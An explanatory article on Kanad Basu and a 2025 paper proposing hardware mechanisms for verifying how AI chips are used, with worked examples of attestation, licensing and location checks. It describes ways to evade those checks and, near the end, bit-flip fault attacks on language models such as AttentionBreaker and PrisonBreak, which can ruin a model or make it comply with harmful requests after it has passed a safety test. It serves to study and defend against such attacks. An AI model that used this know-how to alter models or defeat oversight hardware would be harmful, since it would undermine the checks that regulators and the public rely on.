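# Kanad Basu on hardware-enabled verification of responsible AI development

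## Who Kanad Basu is and what the 2025 paper is

Kanad Basu is a hardware security researcher and an associate professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State. Basu's laboratory works on the reliability and security of computer hardware, including the processors that run AI. Basu and nine co-authors wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models, could carry functions that let outsiders verify how the chips' owners use them. These functions, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, sit in AI hardware or its firmware (the control software that comes with a device) and either report on how the hardware is used or limit that use.

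The idea belongs to compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the chips it depends on. "Compute" here means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

### Career

Basu received a first degree from Jadavpur University in India in 2007 and a doctorate in computer engineering from the University of Florida in 2012, according to RPI's faculty page. IEEE's *Short Biography of Dr. Kanad Basu* (2022) says the thesis was on signal observability in post-silicon validation, the search for faults in chips after manufacture. Engineers can watch every wire in a simulation but can record only a few internal signals in a finished chip, so they have to choose the signals that best allow them to work out the rest. A paper on that choice by Basu and Prabhat Mishra won the best paper award at the International Conference on VLSI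 Design in 2011. An outside verifier of AI chips has a related problem, because they must also infer what a chip did from a few measurements, but the chip's owner may have reason to falsify those measurements.

Basu interned at Intel as a doctoral student, then worked at IBM and at Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, before becoming an assistant research professor at New York University. Basu moved to the University of Texas at Dallas in 2019 and to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in autumn 2025, according to RPI's *ECSE Welcomes New Faculty Members!* (2025). The paper predates the move to RPI and lists Dallas as Basu's affiliation.

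Basu also holds a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. NSF's public record lists an estimated total of $545,801 for August 2025 to February 2030. The project concerns security in embedded hardware, the small computers inside cars, medical devices and military equipment, which are very different from data-centre AI chips. It also involves performance counters, which matter for both. These are circuits that count events such as memory accesses, and engineers build them in for debugging. Security researchers have used them to detect malicious software, but the resulting detectors raise many false alarms, and the project aims to improve on them.

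Basu appears to have given no interviews or testimony on AI policy and to have published nothing on it alone, so the joint paper is the public record of Basu's views on the subject. The closest thing to a solo statement is the abstract of a February 2025 seminar at Rensselaer, *Security*, in which Basu (2025) described hardware as a more robust root of trust (the component that everything else depends on to work correctly) because changing it requires physical access. This reasoning applies well to malware, which usually arrives over a network, but less well to AI governance, where the party under inspection owns the chips and can open the casing at any time. Press coverage has dealt with Basu's other work, such as a tool that checks children's apps against US privacy law, which Help Net Security covered in *Researchers create tool for protecting children's online privacy*.

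### The paper and its authors

The paper grew out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held in August 2024 for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The authors thank ten other participants who joined the discussion but not the writing. The paper is dated April 2025. On 19 July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues gave a ten-minute spotlight talk on it at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

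Basu is the seventh of ten authors. The first three, Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins, are listed as equal contributors. They and the fourth author, James Petrie, worked on AI governance at the time: O'Gara as a doctoral student at Oxford, Kulp as a policy fellow at the think tank RAND, Hodgkins at the Center for AI Safety, and Petrie at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The other six, including Basu, are hardware researchers, most at universities in the United States. One of them, Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, had published with Basu before.

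The authors do not state who wrote which part. They cite earlier work by Kulp and Petrie on the mechanisms, by Vincent Immler on enclosures that detect intrusion, and by Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek on side channels (information that leaks from a chip through its power use, timing or emissions). They cite nothing by Basu, although Basu's laboratory had published on several of the same subjects, including performance counters. Readers can reasonably assume that Basu endorses the paper as a whole, but nobody outside the group can trace a particular proposal to Basu.

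The paper relies on expert judgement and a review of the literature. It discusses four mechanisms: signed reports on training, checks on how chips connect to one another, checks on where chips are, and licences that expire. For each, it describes earlier work, sketches a design, lists possible attacks and sets out open research questions. The authors built no prototype and ran no experiment, so their many statements that a mechanism "could" do something rest on what specialists know about the components. The lists of attacks deserve somewhat more confidence than the designs, because a specialist can often find a weakness by reasoning alone, while confidence that a design is secure usually requires people to have tried hard to break it.

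### Why the authors chose chips

The argument for overseeing AI through its hardware starts from how AI systems have improved. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described a power law linking a neural network's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the data and compute used to train it. For compute alone, the relation is L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the model's error, C is the compute and α is a small positive constant, so multiplying the compute by a given factor reduces the error by a fixed proportion. Developers have increased compute accordingly. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, which compounds to a factor of about a million.

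Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone who has them can copy them and send them around the world. A chip is a physical object that an inspector can count and only one party can hold at a time. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia dominates design and TSMC dominates fabrication, ASML is one of a small number of firms that supply the manufacturing equipment, and most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them could leave almost all other computing alone. By the paper's count, there are also only a handful of frontier developers. Each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically trains on very large clusters, in some cases with over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

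The UN's scientific advisers reached a similar view in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). They judge that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party, and they name compute as one of the most promising areas for verification. They use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" slightly more narrowly, for modified chip designs. Basu, O'Gara and their coauthors also include software updates that use security features already in chips, and functions in network equipment. The broader definition matters because a new chip design can take several years to reach production, while an update might reach chips already installed.

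The case for focusing on chips holds only as long as dangerous systems require large numbers of advanced chips. The authors accept that this may change. If developers could train such systems on consumer devices, many of the proposed approaches would no longer suffice. Training spread over several distant sites would also make it hard to determine a cluster's true size.

The authors also argue that researchers cannot wait for governments to decide what they want, because hardware takes years to change and factories are meanwhile producing growing numbers of chips without the mechanisms. They want to develop tools that governments and AI developers can choose whether to adopt. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the authors think a government that could reliably tell where chips were and what they were doing might have less need to extend those restrictions to more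 countries, which would let chip companies keep more of their customers. They add that any government would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls.

They describe AI as it stood in 2024, naming Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as the frontier. They judge that the models of the time had limited ability to help malicious actors cause large-scale harm, but that this ability was growing. In early 2026, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could potentially help with cyberattacks, after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By late 2026, the strongest models work for long stretches as agents, alone or in large teams, and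 their cybersecurity abilities can no longer be called limited.

The authors want large-scale AI computing to be governable, verifiable, secure and private. Governable means that public authorities can control access to it under rules that democratic nations have agreed on. The authors give governments this role because competition pushes companies to release products before properly assessing the risks. Verifiable means that outsiders can check operators' claims about how they use chips. A company or state that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules has a motive to break them too, and reliable proof of compliance would weaken that motive. Secure means that the infrastructure withstands skilled and well-funded attackers. Private means that trade secrets and citizens are protected, including from the overseer.

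The authors expect any plan to monitor AI chips to face scepticism like that towards the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. The chip had a built-in way for government agencies to access voice communications, and privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use.

Verifiability and privacy are hard to reconcile. The authors do not know whether a monitor could rely on a chip's counters alone or would need to look into the memory that holds the customer's model. They note that wider access increases the risk of leaks and gives attackers more to target. They also leave largely open how democracies that agree on rules would get a state outside their group to accept them, although they suggest that chips could be built to refuse any update that lacks the consent of several international parties.

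### How attestation works

All of this requires an outsider to be able to trust a report from a machine in someone else's building. The standard technique, which the paper describes, is attestation. A device signs a report with a key held inside the device, so an outsider can confirm which device sent the report and that nobody altered it.

1. The chip generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside a security module, a small and separate circuit that performs only cryptographic tasks. The public key goes to the verifier and into a registry that links it to the chip's owner.
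2. The chip collects a measurement, such as the number of operations it has performed or the identity of the firmware it has loaded. Ideally this happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip whose programs and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change.
3. The security module uses the private key to compute a signature from the measurement. If m is the measurement and sk the private key, the signature is σ = Sign(sk, m).
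4. The verifier receives m and σ and, with the public key pk, computes Verify(pk, m, σ). The result is "valid" only if σ came from the matching private key and m has not changed since. Altering one digit of m makes the check fail, and computing a valid σ without sk is infeasible in practice.

US Executive Order 14110, for example, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under attestation, every chip in the cluster would sign its own count, and the verifier would check the signatures and add up the counts. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each would have done 10²¹ operations on average when the total reached the threshold. An owner who submitted reports from only half of the chips would appear to have done half of the work, so the authors also want a check on which chips belong to a cluster.

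A valid signature shows where a report came from, but not that the measurement was correct. The authors warn that if the data entering the security module are corrupt, the output is untrustworthy however well the module works. Ordinary performance counters are a poor source of this data because the user can reset them. The authors therefore propose secure meters, which are performance counters that the chip's owner can neither reset nor falsify.

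The private key needs equal care, because an owner who could read it could sign any figure from any machine. The authors therefore prefer that the chip generate its own keys. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to create a key elsewhere, copy it in and delete the original, and everyone else has to trust that it was deleted. An owner could also resubmit last month's report, since its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

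Some of this already exists commercially. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern processors and some AI chips can prove that the code running on them is unaltered and that they have loaded the expected model. Relying on this proof requires trusting the chip's designer, its manufacturer, and how they manage the keys. If a government checked a rival's data centre this way, both sides would be relying on those companies as well as on the mathematics.

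## What the paper proposes: four ways to check AI chips

A regulator could use signed reports on training to see what AI chips had done, connection checks to see which chips had worked together, and location checks to see roughly where they were. Licences would go further by making chips stop or slow down if they lacked permission to run.

One example can illustrate all of these checks, using hypothetical figures that are not from the paper. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the rate of Nvidia's H100, but achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴, because it spends time waiting for data. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days.

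### Verifiable training and inference

The simplest version is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the signed counts from every chip. It gives the regulator a total without revealing the developer's code or data.

Workload classification would try to distinguish AI from other computing, and training from inference (running a finished model). The total amount of computing is not enough to identify AI work, since a weather simulation can also occupy thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking at the number of chips, whether they run steadily near their peak, and the pattern of messages between them, which depends on how a developer divides a model among the chips. Engineers could write rules for these signs by hand or train a classifier on data from real clusters. The measurements could come from the chips or from network switches.

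Detailed workload verification would check the content of a workload, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The regulator's test would run on the developer's model inside a trusted execution environment, which would release only the result. The regulator would not see the model, and the developer could not prepare the model for the test because it would not see the questions. This is much harder than counting because a large training run splits both the model and the data across many chips, and in some arrangements only a few chips handle the input data. The authors leave open how thousands of protected environments could produce one trustworthy report.

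They expect attackers to falsify the measurements, disguise the workload with irrelevant calculations, or divide it among several data centres or cloud companies. A developer who adds calculations to fool the classifier looks worse in the compute accounts, because the reported total rises. Dividing the workload undermines both the classifier and the accounts. If five companies each supplied 20,000 chips in the example, each would see only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The paper lists resistance to manipulation as a research question. It has no complete answer to divided workloads, though its proposals for checking clusters address part of the problem.

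### Verifiable cluster configuration

Training a frontier model with current methods requires chips to exchange large amounts of data quickly. A regulator who knew which chips had fast connections to one another could check that a developer had reported on all of them. The same functions could also limit how many chips work together, though the authors would reserve this limit for cases where the risk is high enough.

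In the fixed-set approach, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the pod. A pod of 256 chips would need about 31 years to complete the run in the example. However, chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the authors do not know how an operator could replace one without also being able to add extra chips.

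With an adjustable cap, each chip would have a cryptographic identity. Before exchanging data, a chip would check its partner's identity, and it would refuse partners beyond a set number. A regulator could raise or lower that number for a particular customer. This is more convenient, but attackers could also defeat the cap by forging an instruction to raise it. For both designs, the paper proposes that chips detect unauthorised changes and stop working. This depends on tamper protection, which the paper treats as a separate research problem.

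It is also unclear which component should enforce the rules. Cluster-management software can monitor the whole network, but the owner runs it and may be able to alter it. A single chip or switch is easier to secure but can monitor only its immediate neighbours. The paper's preferred solution is to encrypt everything a chip sends to other chips, so that whoever distributes the decryption keys decides which chips can communicate. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, but the faster links between chips would probably need them too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, notes that Nvidia advertises protected computing across large groups of its newer Blackwell chips at close to normal speed. AI developers already want this protection to keep others from stealing their models,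 so some of the necessary hardware may be built even if no regulation requires it.

Limits on connections between chips are vulnerable because of how developers train large models. Several groups of chips can each hold a copy of the model, work on different data, and then combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's parameters. Only these adjustments have to pass between groups, so an attacker might be able to link clusters that were supposed to be separate by compromising only a few devices. The authors suggest slowing one possible route around the limits, through the servers' main processors, which would make evasion harder but not rule it out.

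Training spread over distant sites would make the problem worse. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has an update of two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step lasts ten seconds, sending an update after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Sending one every 500 steps would add only about 3% to the training time. These figures are again illustrative, and less frequent updates may make training less effective. The paper cites INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained across sites around the world in 2024. It has 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, but the authors accept that better methods for distributed training could make limits on connections much less useful.

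They expect distributed training to weaken workload reports and cluster limits the most, because a verifier may be unable to tell how large the effective cluster is. It should affect location checks and licences less, since both apply to each chip separately. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, so inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They suggest testing a random sample of small jobs. If a developer split a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs, the inspectors would have a better than 99.99% chance of examining at least one, but they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

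### Location verification

The paper cites evidence that buyers have diverted large numbers of AI chips to countries under US export controls. Location checks would let an honest owner show cheaply that their chips had not been diverted.

A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the signal travels both ways, the chip is at most d = v × t ÷ 2 away, where v is the signal's speed and t is the time. Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, the limit is 1,500 km. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

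The difference between the two limits matters if a restricted country begins, say, 1,200 km from the server. A verifier who assumed fibre would conclude that the chip was outside the country, but an owner with a fast private radio link might be able to reply from inside it. No link can beat the 1,500 km limit, so a careful verifier would use that figure and look for a server closer to the chip.

Replies take longer than either limit implies, because internet traffic follows indirect routes and waits in queues. Some protocols correct for typical delays to estimate distance more precisely. An owner with an unusually direct connection could exploit this correction, which would make the chip appear closer to the server than it is. O'Gara and colleagues propose repeated measurements from many servers, which would be hard to deceive consistently. Deliberately slow replies are less of a threat,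 because the regulator can assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the measurements do not rule that out. That policy would also flag honest owners with poor connections, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how to limit these false alarms.

Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or interfere with their clocks. The authors propose using many well-protected servers and cite a protocol that still works when a certain share of them is compromised. Satellites might give better accuracy near borders. Attackers can imitate GPS signals, but Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated ones that are harder to fake. Owners would need antennas, and probably a secure clock near the chip.

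The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because a second chip in a permitted country could then answer in place of the first. The authors say the method requires keys that owners cannot read. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A working system would have to tell millions of chips apart, which is much harder.

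How good the method has to be depends on its purpose. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the general problem of locating chips, which has several unresolved issues, from the narrower one of showing that chips are not in restricted countries. A radius of 1,500 km is far too wide to identify the building a chip is in, but it can be enough to rule out a country on another continent.

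### Offline licensing

A licence in this scheme is a small digital file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the owner gets another licence. Offline licences do not need a reliable connection between the chip and the licence provider, so they could suit data centres cut off from the internet for security.

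The cryptography reverses the roles in attestation: the provider signs and the chip verifies. Each chip holds the provider's public key in memory that the owner cannot change. On receiving a licence, it makes three checks:

1. The signature must match the provider's public key, which stops owners from writing their own licences.
2. The device number in the licence must match the chip's own permanent number, so one licence cannot serve many chips.
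3. The licence number must be higher than that of the last licence used, so an owner cannot use an old licence again. (The paper has the chip reject only lower numbers, but it would have to reject an equal one too.)

A meter then tracks the work, and a throttling function restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. In the example, a one-day licence would cover about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip, and the whole run would use about 2.9 million licences. A provider who had issued that many to one developer would know about the run even if the chips were in ten countries, provided that all of them needed licences. Short licences also limit the value of a stolen chip, but they must be renewed more often.

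How much work a licence permits depends on what the chip meters. An earlier paper by James Petrie, one of the ten authors, recommends counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. But cycles measure time more directly than work. In one day's worth of cycles, a chip running at full capacity could perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about two and a half times as many as at 40% capacity. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that tracking several quantities would make tampering harder and let regulators adapt if the important inputs to AI change.

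If a meter lost its total when the chip was switched off, the owner could start again from zero. The paper proposes monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value without power. Constant saving would wear out the memory, so the counter might save its value every hour and use a small reserve of electricity to save once more if the power failed. Without that reserve, each interruption could erase up to an hour's work from the count, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in the example. Licence numbers change less often, so the chip could record each change by burning a tiny fuse, which is very hard to undo. With a secure clock, licences could expire, so that owners could not collect many and use them all at once.

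Licensing requires the regulator to know the least about what a developer is doing, but it gives the regulator the most power, because the regulator can disable a chip by refusing to renew its license. The authors would use licensing only where the risks justify it or the chip's owner is not trusted.

### What an international agreement would need

Rival states would have to trust such tools to check each other, and calls for them have grown since the paper appeared. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on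 AI oversight within a year* (2026).

A treaty also needs a rule based on something measurable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for more precise rules, on the grounds that AI safety is too poorly understood to support them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, sets out what a verifier would have to establish about any rule on large-scale AI. Its scheme can be used to see which gaps the four mechanisms fill and what could replace them if states did not trust the chips.

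| What the verifier must establish | Tools inside the AI chip | Tools outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers did the work they declared | Signed records of how chips produced a result | Repeating random parts of the work on trusted chips |
| The models, data and code follow the rules | Tests in a protected environment | Tests on separate, trusted chips |
| Known clusters did no other large-scale work | Complete signed records | Power meters, or devices that record traffic between chips |
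| There are no hidden clusters | Chips that refuse to run forbidden work | Tracking chips from factory to destruction |

The paper's training reports address the first two rows, and its cluster checks help with the third. Location checks and licences are relevant to the fourth. A treaty would need all four, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so where the checks were weakest. If three checks each caught 90% of violations and the other caught 20%, a state that knew these rates would be caught only 20% of the time.

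Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent layers, each able to cover the whole list. One relies on features inside AI chips and two on external devices, which would record network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Features inside the chip would give the clearest view of its work, but they also face the most severe security problems, because the same chip does the work and checks it, and the verifier may not trust the company that made it. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the internal and external hardware until research has advanced substantially. The methods based on people need less preparation, but it is uncertain how well they would work.

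Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing and think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their two schemes uses the confidential-computing features already in some AI chips, which protect data during processing. In the other, network equipment computes a cryptographic commitment for the data passing through it. This is a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The operator keeps the data and later sends whatever the verifier wants to test to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the result.

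The network devices have a practical advantage over new features in AI chips because they can use older, simpler circuits, which both sides could inspect or manufacture together. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can examine them all without destroying the chip. If inspectors take one chip apart, no one can prove that a surviving chip is identical to it. The Oxford report estimates that external devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. The weak point is the neutral data centre, which both schemes depend on. The report acknowledges that it raises security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

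The United Nations advisers' brief also proposes starting without new chips, by using self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. It describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing hardware. These could show how much energy chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing. The experts the advisers consulted disagreed widely about verification built into hardware. The most optimistic estimate was that it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible.

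These studies share many contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the RAND working paper. He also joined the expert discussion behind the UN brief, as did three of his co-authors on the Oxford report and one on the RAND paper. The studies also do not disagree sharply with O'Gara and colleagues, who count network equipment among their mechanisms and suggest that a separate processor could do the monitoring without slowing the AI chip. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote both that paper and the RAND one. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed adding hardware to AI chips for agreements among several states. In the version the Oxford report describes, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip so that states need not trust the chip itself.

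Two of the four mechanisms would also need political changes. Armed forces will not want to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it, and let its owner move it to a secret place while it continued to send proof that nobody had opened it. They call this speculative. If the verifying state issues the licences, it can disable its rival's chips, but if the rival issues its own under observation, it can leave the agreement and keep its chips running. States could instead divide the power to sign licences among several parties, but if every party had to agree, any one of them could block all new licences.

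## What Basu's laboratory studies show

The mechanisms in the 2025 paper need counters that show what a chip is doing, stored data that stay correct, and chips without hidden changes or serious design flaws. Basu's laboratory has worked on all three, but Basu appears never to have publicly connected this research to the paper, so any link is an inference from the subject matter. The relevant studies date from 2025 or earlier. As of April 2026, the only 2026 paper on RPI's list of Basu's publications was about error correction in quantum computers.

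### Performance counters as detectors

The closest precedent for checking legal compliance from inside a chip is COPPTCHA, which Basu, Suha Hussain, Ujjwal Gupta and Ramesh Karri published in 2020. The tool uses a device's hardware activity to detect apps that break the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Classifying AI workloads would rest on the same idea, that low-level activity can show whether a program follows a rule. But an AI developer typically controls the chips and chooses what runs on them, whereas an inspector can run a suspect app on their own phone, where the app's developer cannot tamper with the measurements.

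Malware is a more demanding test because its writers try to avoid detection. In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) trained a decision tree and a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, using counter readings from 300 of each run on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. The four counters recorded events such as the processor mispredicting a program's next step or failing to find data in its fast memory.

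They then reproduced an attack that other researchers had published in 2019, in which a harmless program runs alongside the malware and raises some of the counts until the combined readings look harmless. As a defence, they trained classifiers on different sets of counters and chose one at random for each batch of readings, so that an attacker would not know which counts to change. They repeated the test after adding everyday software, such as web browsers and word processors, to the training data. They also ran a smaller version of the test on an x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers.

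The table gives the share of malware that the detectors caught. (Kuruvila and colleagues call this share "precision", a word that usually means the share of alarms that are correct.)

| Test | Classifier | No disguise | Disguised | Disguised, with random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | Decision tree | 74.2% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Raspberry Pi | Neural network | 72.1% | 51.0% | 73.2% |
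| Raspberry Pi, everyday software added | Decision tree | 75.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| Raspberry Pi, everyday software added | Neural network | 71.2% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| x86 processor | Decision tree | 82.3% | 45.1% | 70.8% |
| x86 processor | Neural network | 84.3% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

The disguise made the detectors almost useless, since flipping a coin would catch half of the malware. Random switching recovered most of the loss on the Raspberry Pi but left the x86 detectors 11.5 percentage points below their original level. The samples were small, with 50 malicious programs in each Raspberry Pi test and 15 in the x86 test. With 50 programs, chance alone could move a result by about ten points in either direction, so the small differences in the table mean little. The effect of the disguise is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

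Kuruvila and colleagues also calculated how hard it would be to guess which counters the defence was using. The Raspberry Pi has 20 counters and can record four at once, so the number of possible sets is

C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4) = 6,195,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A defender can train one classifier for each set and use any two or more of them, which gives 2⁶¹⁹⁵ − 6,195 − 1 combinations, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁸⁶⁴. They conclude that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

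This figure greatly overstates the protection. The main tests used only two classifiers, and there are about 19 million possible pairs. Adding more classifiers made detection worse because the defender had to use less informative counters. With five classifiers, the neural networks caught 65.5% of disguised malware, down from 76% with two. An attacker may not need to guess the exact combination if raising a few commonly used counts fools most of the classifiers. The tests strengthened the original disguise but did not include an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

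Kuruvila and colleagues think an attacker is very unlikely to disguise more than two or three sets of counters at once, because small devices have limited resources. This argument for the defence also does not apply to AI, because a developer with 100,000 AI chips has far more computing power to use for a disguise.

The disguise can only raise counts, another limit on the attack that would help a regulator. A developer could add memory accesses to a training run but could not remove the matrix multiplications that training requires. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters should track arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, and the use of tensor cores, the circuits that perform these multiplications. High totals would be hard to pass off as ordinary computing, although a developer might still make training resemble inference, which uses the same circuits.

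Neither processor in the study is an AI chip, and the task was to detect malware rather than AI training. Malware and harmless software both vary widely, while large training runs are steady and repetitive, so a classifier might recognise training much more reliably. The error rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well a regulator's classifier would work. They are better evidence that a detector can perform reasonably on ordinary programs and fail on deliberately disguised ones, so any classifier for AI chips would need testing against people trying to fool it.

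### False alarms in a large cluster

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent chips, a single check of a 100,000-chip cluster flags 1,000 of them. The Raspberry Pi detectors were much less accurate. Their published scores imply that, before any disguise, the decision tree wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless activity and the neural network about 20%. At those rates, one check of the same cluster would flag 20,000 to 24,000 innocent chips.

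Most alarms can be false even when the detector seems fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 chips are breaking a rule, and that the detector catches 76% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would produce 76 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an inspector who investigated every alarm would find no violation in 93% of cases.

A regulator could look at the whole cluster instead. If the errors on different chips were independent, the number of false alarms would nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, and the regulator could investigate only when the total was well above that. But chips in a cluster often run the same program, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If a climate simulation happened to resemble AI training, the detector might flag every chip running it, and checking again would give the same wrong result. Combining many readings could even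 help someone who disguised a program well. On the x86 processor, the detectors classified fewer than half of the disguised samples correctly, so a majority vote over many similar readings would tend to classify the malware as harmless.

O'Gara and colleagues raise the related problem that false alerts from enclosures that respond to tampering could interrupt training. If every chip had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alert in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day, or about 800 during a 29-day training run. This would be a nuisance if each alert sent a message to an inspector, but much more disruptive if it erased the chip's keys or disabled the chip.

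### Faults in AI models

Attestation also assumes that the bits stored in a chip stay correct. In a fault attack, someone causes errors in a chip or its memory to change what the chip does. One such error is a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. An attacker can sometimes cause bit flips by accessing one row of memory cells so often that neighbouring rows lose their charge.

*AttentionBreaker* (2024), by Sanjay Das, Basu and five others, examines how few bit flips can ruin a large language model. Three flips reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, from 67.3% to zero. If each parameter uses eight bits, the model contains 64 billion bits, so the attack changed fewer than one in 20 billion.

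The hard part is finding the right bits. *Invisible Hands* (2025), by another group, reports that random bit flips do not disrupt a language model. Earlier search methods had to recalculate the model's sensitivity to changes after every flip, which the journal version of *AttentionBreaker* (2025) describes as impractical for the largest models. Das, Basu and their coauthors instead used an evolutionary search, which keeps the most damaging candidates and varies them. They ran it on four Nvidia A100 AI chips.

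Other groups have since made such attacks more efficient. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip can reduce accuracy to near zero in several language models, and that the critical bits are spread across many layers and types of parameter. This spread makes it harder to defend a model by protecting only its most important bits, an approach that Das and Basu explored in 2025 for small AI devices exposed to radiation. The approach may work well against accidental errors, which strike at random, but an attacker will look for unprotected bits. *Invisible Hands* reports that an attacker can find vulnerable places in a model without knowing the victim's data or task, so keeping these secret offers little protection.

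Severe damage is easy to notice. *SilentStriker* (2025) points out that the bit flips in Basu's study make the model produce gibberish, and presents an attack meant to reduce performance while keeping the output fluent. It also discusses PrisonBreak, an attack that makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests but leaves it useful for other purposes. A model could therefore pass a regulator's safety test and then be altered. A verifier could detect the change by keeping a cryptographic commitment to the tested model and having the chip recompute it from time to time, since even one flipped bit would change the result.

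The effect of bit flips on keys and meters matters more for the paper's mechanisms, but *AttentionBreaker* did not test it. A flip in a private key would usually make the chip's signatures fail the verifier's check. This could stop an honest owner from proving compliance, but it would not normally let a dishonest one forge a report. In some signature schemes, a faulty signature can also reveal information about the key, which is worse. Designers can reduce this risk by making the chip check each signature before sending it.

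A meter is more vulnerable, because a wrong count can look like a right one. In the earlier example of a 10²⁶-operation training run, each chip's count reaches 10²¹, a number with 70 binary digits. The first digit represents 2⁶⁹, or about 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so flipping it would erase 59% of the chip's recorded work. The chip would then put a valid signature on the false total. A verifier would notice if the count had fallen below the previous report, but might not if the chip had done most of its work since that report.

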